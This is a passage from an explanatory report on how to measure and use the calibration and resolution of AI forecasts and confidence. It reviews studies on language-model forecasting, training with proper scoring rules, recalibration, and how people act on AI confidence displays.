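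To compare test sets with different base rates, we can divide resolution by base-rate uncertainty. The result is 16% for Opus on the newer questions, the same as for Moderate. Gemini 3 Pro reaches 41% in the study by Bosse and colleagues, and Strong would reach 64%. The two studies used different questions, and Gemini 3 Pro had research to read, so its higher score does not show that it forecasts better than Opus.

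### Comparisons with markets and people

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared models with prediction-market prices on 144 questions from September 2026. The average forecast of four models was about as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. The resolution comparison is rough, because with so few questions split into ten bins, even random forecasts can have a measured resolution of 0.016.

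The missing resolution seems to come more from what the models read than from how they reasoned. In the cases where the models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models missed as to information they misread. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. An evaluator who lets each model use its own search tool is therefore partly comparing search tools.

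A model can also look far more informative than it is if it searches after the event. Tao and colleagues saved search results every two days while the questions were open. When they repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, the results nearly revealed the answer to up to 92% of the questions, despite filters meant to exclude later pages.

*ForecastGym* points to resolution as the main weakness, but the earlier *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that language models have a particular problem with calibration, because expert human forecasters typically have an ECE of only 0.03 to 0.05. The paper tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the experts. But the human figures come from other questions, and the experts' better Brier scores could reflect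 higher resolution as well as better calibration.

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares the overall accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Overall accuracy also doesn't separate calibration from resolution, so a system could match the superforecasters with better calibration and lower resolution, or the reverse. Someone who can already see a market price needs to know how much a model's forecast adds to it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, reports that the models add close to none.

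Even when a study reports calibration and resolution separately, a small sample can leave its results inconclusive. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) organised agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and predicted how each would affect calibration and resolution. Three of the five predictions were right. But with only 100 questions, no difference between two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

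### Training models on a proper score

A developer can train a model to forecast by rewarding it with a proper score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B this way in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using 7,076 questions from the news. For each question, the model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Training then made the model more likely to produce the reasoning whose forecasts scored above the average of the eight. They repeated this with five different scores as the reward and tested each resulting model on 965 new questions.

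They used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three parts. *Bias* is a constant tendency to forecast too high or too low. *Information* is the variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and *noise* is the variation that doesn't.

These parts do not match calibration and resolution exactly, because removing noise improves both. Removing bias improves only calibration, and extra information mainly raises resolution. Suppose we add bias to Moderate by raising every forecast 10 points, so that it gives 40% or 80%. The calibration error rises to 0.01 and the resolution stays at 0.04. Suppose we instead add noise by swapping Moderate's two original forecasts at random one time in ten. Shipments with a forecast of 70% would then be late only 66% of the time, so the resolution would fall to 0.026 and the calibration error would rise to 0.002.

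The last three columns of the table give each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
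| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Weighted towards low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the total improvement under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, which suggests the original leaned towards "yes", like the models in the study by Bosse and colleagues. A developer could have removed much of that bias without training, by relabelling the forecasts, but relabelling could not have produced the smaller gains in information.

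Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of two rewards, logarithmic and Brier. The average AUROC was 0.74 for both, and the Brier scores were almost the same, but for different reasons. The Brier reward made predictions more informative, while the logarithmic reward made them less noisy and less biased.

Noise matters less to a user who can ask the same question several times. In the main comparison, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161 and its AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771. The original model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from training with the Brier reward.

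Training an advisor for a particular group of users by weighting the reward towards their thresholds has had discouraging results so far. The reward weighted towards 50% should suit users with thresholds near 50%, but when Turtel and colleagues graded all five trained models by that reward, the model trained on it came last and the Brier-trained model came first. They trained only one model with the weighted reward, so the result may be due to chance.

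### When training improves discrimination

Training can add more information when the model has a lot to learn about the subject. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested, such as whether a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. Half were true. The models were given results from related experiments and estimated the probability that each hypothesis was true.

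Without special training, Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.737, so both could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones to some extent. But neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. Their calibration errors must therefore have been about as large as their resolutions. On average, their forecasts were too low.

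Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, on the Brier and logarithmic scores. Training improved both calibration and discrimination in the best version, which had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. Telling models that half the hypotheses were true improved calibration only slightly and worsened discrimination.

When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed well calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The model tested on genetic association studies kept only 26% of the improvement in Brier score achieved by a model trained on all three areas, while the one tested on the effects of drugs on cells kept 70%. Calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were true in every area. A new subject with a different base rate would be a harder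 test.

### What recalibration can change

Developers often recalibrate forecasts after training. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which matched superforecasters on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions, uses *Platt scaling*. This method multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the new forecast is a strictly increasing function $g$ of the old one.

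A strictly increasing function never gives two different forecasts the same new value. The cases that share the new forecast $g(p)$ are therefore exactly the cases that shared the old forecast $p$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid g(p)\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p\,].$$

Hebling Vieira writes resolution as the variance of this conditional average, so resolution cannot change. An advisor's position in the Blackwell order cannot change either, because it does not depend on how the advisor labels its forecasts.

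Merging forecasts, by contrast, can make an advisor less informative. Suppose an evaluator recalibrates Rare with two bins, one for forecasts below 50% and one for the rest. The second bin contains the shipments that Rare put at 50% or 100%, and 54% of them are late. The new forecasts, 0% and 54%, are perfectly calibrated, but resolution falls from 0.04 to 0.022. A firm with a threshold of 0.8 could gain 0.016 per shipment from Rare's original forecasts but gains nothing from the merged ones. Merging is a garbling, so it can never move an advisor up the Blackwell order, and it moves the advisor down whenever the merged forecasts had different true frequencies.

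Merging can also happen before recalibration. When Igoe and colleagues asked models to write out their probabilities, each model used fewer than 100 different numbers across about 13,000 forecasts. A version that read the probability from inside the model gave 18 to 50 times as many distinct values. It also had the best AUROC, but it was trained differently from the others, so the finer scale may not be the reason.

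A recalibration method can raise resolution only if it uses something besides the original forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a trained calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. A strictly increasing function of the original forecasts would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the calibrator also changed how the forecasts were ranked. The AUROC rose only slightly, which suggests that most of the improvement in Brier score came from better calibration.

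### Confidence in a model's own answers

People also ask language models questions that already have an answer, and want to know how far to trust each reply. The model then forecasts whether its own answer is right. This makes models harder to compare, because each one forecasts a different event with a different base rate. The Blackwell order compares advisors on the same event, so it does not apply directly.

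Two hypothetical models answer the same open-ended questions. *Accurate* is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 95%. *Selective* is right 70% of the time, and its confidence is 100% whenever it is right and 0% whenever it is wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Selective scores higher on every measure of how informative the confidence is. Its resolution is 0.21, compared with 0 for Accurate, and its AUROC is 1, compared with 0.5.

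Suppose a user gains 1 from acting on a correct answer, loses $L$ by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 by skipping the question. With Accurate, the user earns $0.95-0.05L$ per question by acting on every answer. With Selective, the user acts on the correct answers, skips the rest and earns 0.70. Accurate is better when

$$0.95-0.05L>0.70,$$

which means when $L$ is below 5.

| Cost of an error, $L$ | Payoff with Accurate | Payoff with Selective |
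|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 19 or more | 0 | 0.70 |

Someone drafting trivia questions might choose Accurate, and someone looking up drug doses might choose Selective. But both would choose Selective if they ranked the two by resolution or by the Brier score of the stated confidence.

The value function $V$ still helps here. Acting on an answer with confidence $c$ earns $c-(1-c)L$ on average, which is positive when $c$ is above the threshold $t=L/(1+L)$. The user's expected payoff is therefore

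$$(1+L)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(c-t,\,0)]=(1+L)\,V(t).$$

When two calibrated advisors forecast the same event, their $V$ curves both start at the base rate. Here each curve starts at the model's accuracy, so $V(0)$ is 0.95 for Accurate and 0.70 for Selective. The curves cross at $t=5/6$ ($L=5$). For one model to be at least as good as the other at every $L$, its curve must never be lower. That includes $t=0$, where errors carry no penalty, so the model must be at least as accurate as the other, however high its resolution.

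The example depends on the questions having many possible answers. If they were yes-or-no questions, a user could reverse Selective's answer whenever its confidence was 0% and would be right every time. We could then treat each model as forecasting the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Both would be forecasting the same event, so the Blackwell order would apply and Selective would dominate.

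Real models fall between these extremes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions to predict football results and state their overall confidence in each prediction. The result a model considered most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of predictions and 73.1% of the time in the highest-confidence group. With the payoffs above, acting on a prediction is worthwhile only if $L$ is below about 1 for the lowest-confidence group and below about 2.7 for the highest.

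The models' stated confidence was not a calibrated probability of being right, and they used the scale differently, so the researchers had to rank each model's predictions separately. A user would need a similar record of each model's predictions before applying a threshold to its confidence.

A user who has such records for two models may not have to choose between them. Suppose $L=5$, so that Accurate and Selective are each worth 0.70. If their errors are independent, someone who follows Selective when its confidence is 100%, and Accurate otherwise, earns $0.70+0.30\times0.70=0.91$. If all of Accurate's errors fall on questions that Selective also gets wrong, Accurate is right on only 25 of every 30 questions where Selective's confidence is below 100%. At $L=5$, following Accurate on those questions only breaks even, so it adds nothing to using Selective alone.

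## Whether people decide better with a more informative advisor

An advisor that ranks higher in the Blackwell order is at least as good for every user who responds optimally, but real users often don't. In the deepfake study by Guo and colleagues, for example, people who had seen an AI's predictions captured only about 30% of the available information value.

Even a user who responds optimally may make worse decisions with better advice, if the advice changes what else they find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that decisions can get worse and then better as advice becomes more informative. When the firm in the earlier example got Moderate's forecasts for free, the value of its courier decisions fell from \$200 to \$100 per shipment, because it stopped buying Strong's. If it got Strong's for free instead, the value would be \$200 again.

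### AIs that show when they are right

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied people who answer a question, see an AI's answer and confidence, and then decide whether to switch. They use *metacognitive sensitivity* to mean the AI's ability to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, and they measure it by the AUROC of the AI's confidence (AUC for short).

A less accurate AI can help more if it has a higher AUC. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time. If an AI is right 66% of the time but always equally confident, the best they can do is follow it every time and be right 66% of the time. If another AI is right only 55% of the time, but the person can always tell from its confidence whether it is right, they can follow it when it is right and otherwise use their own answer. They would then be right $0.55+0.45\times0.55\approx80\%$ of the time.

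Li and Steyvers's model covers the cases in between. On the log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Let $\theta$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's. A person who follows the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right will be right with probability

$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]+h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}h-\operatorname{logit}\theta}{d}-\frac d2,$$

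where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit means log-odds. The first term covers the cases where the person follows a correct AI, and the second covers those where they keep their own answer and are right. If the person is right 55% of the time, an AI with 55% accuracy needs an AUC of about 0.90 to be as helpful as one with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76. If the person is almost always wrong, they should always follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters.

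Li and Steyvers tested the model by asking 110 people to watch short animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was most common. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after each trial. The last column gives the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time, the average accuracy without advice.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
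|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better with AIs that discriminated better, and they got most of the gain that the formula predicts. The 55% AI also helped significantly more than the first three 66% AIs. (People can beat the formula if they know which of their own answers are shaky, because it treats them all as equally reliable.)

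The experiment had only 21 to 23 people per group, and an AUC of 0.99 is unusually high. The groups' AIs probably also differed in calibration, since an AI can't be calibrated if its confidence varies but is unrelated to whether it is right. The trade-off between accuracy and AUC may also be uncommon in practice. Among 102 versions of open language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had higher AUCs too (correlation 0.84).

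### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People in that experiment could learn from feedback how far to trust the AI. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this learning directly in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people an AI's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the AI was right. The AI was comparing dot counts that were secretly equal, so its confidence was the only clue. It was right half the time. Each person saw one of four displays for 50 trials.

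| Display | Best rule | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Apart from rounding, the four displays are relabellings of the same signal, so they are equally informative in Blackwell's sense. Someone who knew the best rule would be right about 97% of the time with any of them. (None was calibrated, not even the standard one, where a stated 70% was right almost every time.)

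People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials, but many did not learn to use the reversed display. In that group, 44% were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each person adjusts two numbers after each trial: their general trust in the AI and their sensitivity to its confidence. By the end, the people who had failed to learn had a sensitivity of about zero, so they were ignoring the AI's confidence instead of reversing it.

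A user can use a miscalibrated advisor almost as well as a calibrated one if the correction is simple and feedback is immediate. Someone who finds out only years later whether a loan was repaid has much less chance to learn the correction.

Users also need to know how good their own judgment is. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which AI helped people with low ability more. But among people of equal ability, those with more accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more.

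### Overconfident displays

An early and much-quoted result seemed to show that people could decide better with an uncalibrated advisor. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated an AI's confidence on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. For instance, they showed 80% instead of 70%. According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), people's final answers were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate with the exaggerated confidence.

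Exaggerating the AI's confidence only relabelled its advice, so it added no information. It helped because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who tended to ignore its advice when its stated confidence was only 60% or 70%. Higher numbers made them follow the advice more often, and the advice was usually right.

Later studies found that overconfidence did more harm than good. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants had trouble noticing when an AI was miscalibrated. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident than when it showed the right level of confidence.

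Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found the largest difference, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. On eight puzzles the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven others it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the first set but only 2 on the second.

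The result from Fregosi and colleagues is better read as evidence about discrimination than about calibration. They call the first set "calibrated", but calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and a single low-confidence answer that turns out right is not a calibration error. People follow confident advice, so they gain when the AI is confident about the right answers and gain almost nothing when it is confident about the wrong ones.

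These findings are compatible because exaggerating an AI's confidence can help people who underuse an AI that is better than they are, but can hurt people who already trust it enough. A designer who doesn't know which kind of user will see the display has no good reason to exaggerate.

### Merging forecasts on purpose

*Calibrated coarsening* can push hesitant users towards good advice without showing them false numbers. It merges forecast levels into a few messages, with the cut-offs chosen to offset users' mistakes. The courier company used the same operation to sell more couriers, but here the aim is to help the user.

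Suppose a calibrated advisor forecasts 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% equally often, and the firm's threshold is 50%. The manager distrusts the advisor and sends a courier only if the forecast is at least 70%. The manager therefore acts only on the 90% forecasts and earns $0.25\times0.4=0.10$ per shipment. Now suppose the advisor reports only whether its forecast is above or below 50%. These two reports correspond to calibrated forecasts of 75% and 25%. The manager acts on every 75% forecast and earns $0.5\times0.25=0.125$ per shipment, the most anyone with the firm's threshold could earn from the full forecasts.

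The merged advisor is a garbling of the original, so no user who responds optimally can do better with it. The manager does better only because merging the 60% forecasts with the 90% ones hides the cases the manager would have got wrong. A user with a threshold of 0.8 who responded optimally would earn 0.025 per shipment with the full forecasts and nothing with the merged ones.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, prove a result for yes-or-no decisions in which the user combines private information wrongly with the AI's forecast. If a designer knows what that information is, some two-message version of the forecast leads to better decisions than the full forecast. A designer who doesn't know it should usually put the cut-off between the two messages close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. This advice assumes that moving the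 cut-off slightly would hardly change who follows the message, and that those who follow it are typical of all users.

In a test of the idea, 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience decided whether to approve real past loan applications. Each specialist judged ten applications with each of five displays and earned \$0.10 for each correct decision. Wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one were equally costly, so in theory, the best cut-off was 50%.

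| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI at a cut-off of 50% would have been right 82% of the time. The AI had already used everything in the application, so the specialists had no information to add, but they gave their own reading too much weight. The full probability gave them more opportunity to do so. They also decided about 7% faster with the 50% message than with the full probability.

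The advantage of the 50% message over the full probability shrinks from 4 percentage points to about 3 when the analysis accounts for differences between applications. The setting also favoured coarsening, because the 50% message contained everything an optimal user needed for this decision. People with useful information of their own would need the exact probability to combine the two properly. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in a fact-checking study, so coarsening doesn't help every kind of user.

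### What people learn from watching an AI

An AI's probabilities might also teach people to make better forecasts themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this on 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the answer after each one, and then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each. In the last phase they had neither feedback nor the AI, so the experiment measures what they had learned rather than how well they used advice.

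All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but three groups of 100 saw them in different forms. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.036. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which had an error of 0.005 and were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the cells. The third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

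Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the original, miscalibrated probabilities and hardly changed in the other two groups. All three groups became more accurate, by 3 to 4 percentage points. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group that saw the miscalibrated probabilities, but this was not clearly more than in the others.

Informativeness can't explain this pattern. The original and recalibrated probabilities are relabellings of each other, so they were equally informative (apart from rounding), and the yes-or-no version was a garbling of both. Yet people learned no more from the recalibrated version than from the yes-or-no one.

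A better explanation is that people copied the AI's general level of certainty. The novices began by giving very confident answers but were right only about 70% of the time. Their Brier score in the first phase was roughly 0.25, no better than Flat's. The cautious AI's level of certainty suited them, whereas the recalibrated AI was even more certain than they were, though with much better reason.

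An exploratory Blackwell comparison also suggests that participants learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about. Recalibrating their judgments before the area test removes the effect of any overall shift in certainty. After this step, judgments from the last phase were only slightly more informative than those from the first in all three groups, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers judged this from a graph, without a formal test.

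*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) similarly found that when people make decisions with an AI, their confidence in their own judgment moves towards the AI's. Overconfident people become better calibrated if the AI is less confident than they are, but worse calibrated if it is more confident.

### Recognising an informative advisor

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, in which people choose between two calibrated advisors with different resolutions, such as Moderate and Strong. The closest experiments suggest that people would often pick the more informative advisor, but for an unreliable reason.

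*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* describes three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer an extreme, overconfident advisor to a moderate, reasonably well calibrated one. Psychologist Eric Stone, one of the researchers, explained in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people believe a more confident advisor has been right more often, even when that isn't true.

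Preferring extreme forecasts leads to good choices among calibrated advisors but doesn't protect against exaggeration. A user can't tell Strong from the exaggerated version of Moderate without seeing outcomes. A user who keeps count could usually learn from about 24 shipments that the exaggerated forecasts are right only 70% of the time.

People may also underestimate how much better a more informative advisor is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people could pay for signals of different strengths. They bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than someone who valued signals only for their use in the task would have. Buying several signals of one kind differs from choosing an advisor, but the same mistake would make Moderate and Strong seem closer in value than they are.

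Whether an advisor agrees with people can also affect their choice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose between AI advisors that agreed with their decisions, their reasoning or both. At first they chose an advisor that shared only their reasoning about 10 percentage points more often than one that shared only their decisions, but this preference almost vanished when they chose advisors for new tasks. Agreement is a poor guide to how much an advisor adds, because an advisor that always agrees with the user will never change a decision.

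After trying every display, the loan specialists could also choose one, and 69 asked for the full probability, 45 for a yes-or-no message and 35 for no AI. Of those who had done best with one of the yes-or-no messages, only 31% chose that format, and half chose the full probability. But each person made just ten decisions per display, so luck would have had a large effect on which one seemed best for them.

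Accuracy labels can help people choose among AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants hand decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about the systems, participants were bad at judging when to rely on them and improved little with experience. When each system had an accuracy label, they mostly avoided the poor ones. But even participants with full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which cost them around 20% of what they could have earned.

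The labels in that study showed accuracy, not resolution or value at a particular threshold. An accuracy label would show 70% for Moderate and 58% for Rare, so a firm with a threshold of 0.8 might choose Moderate, even though Moderate is worthless to it.
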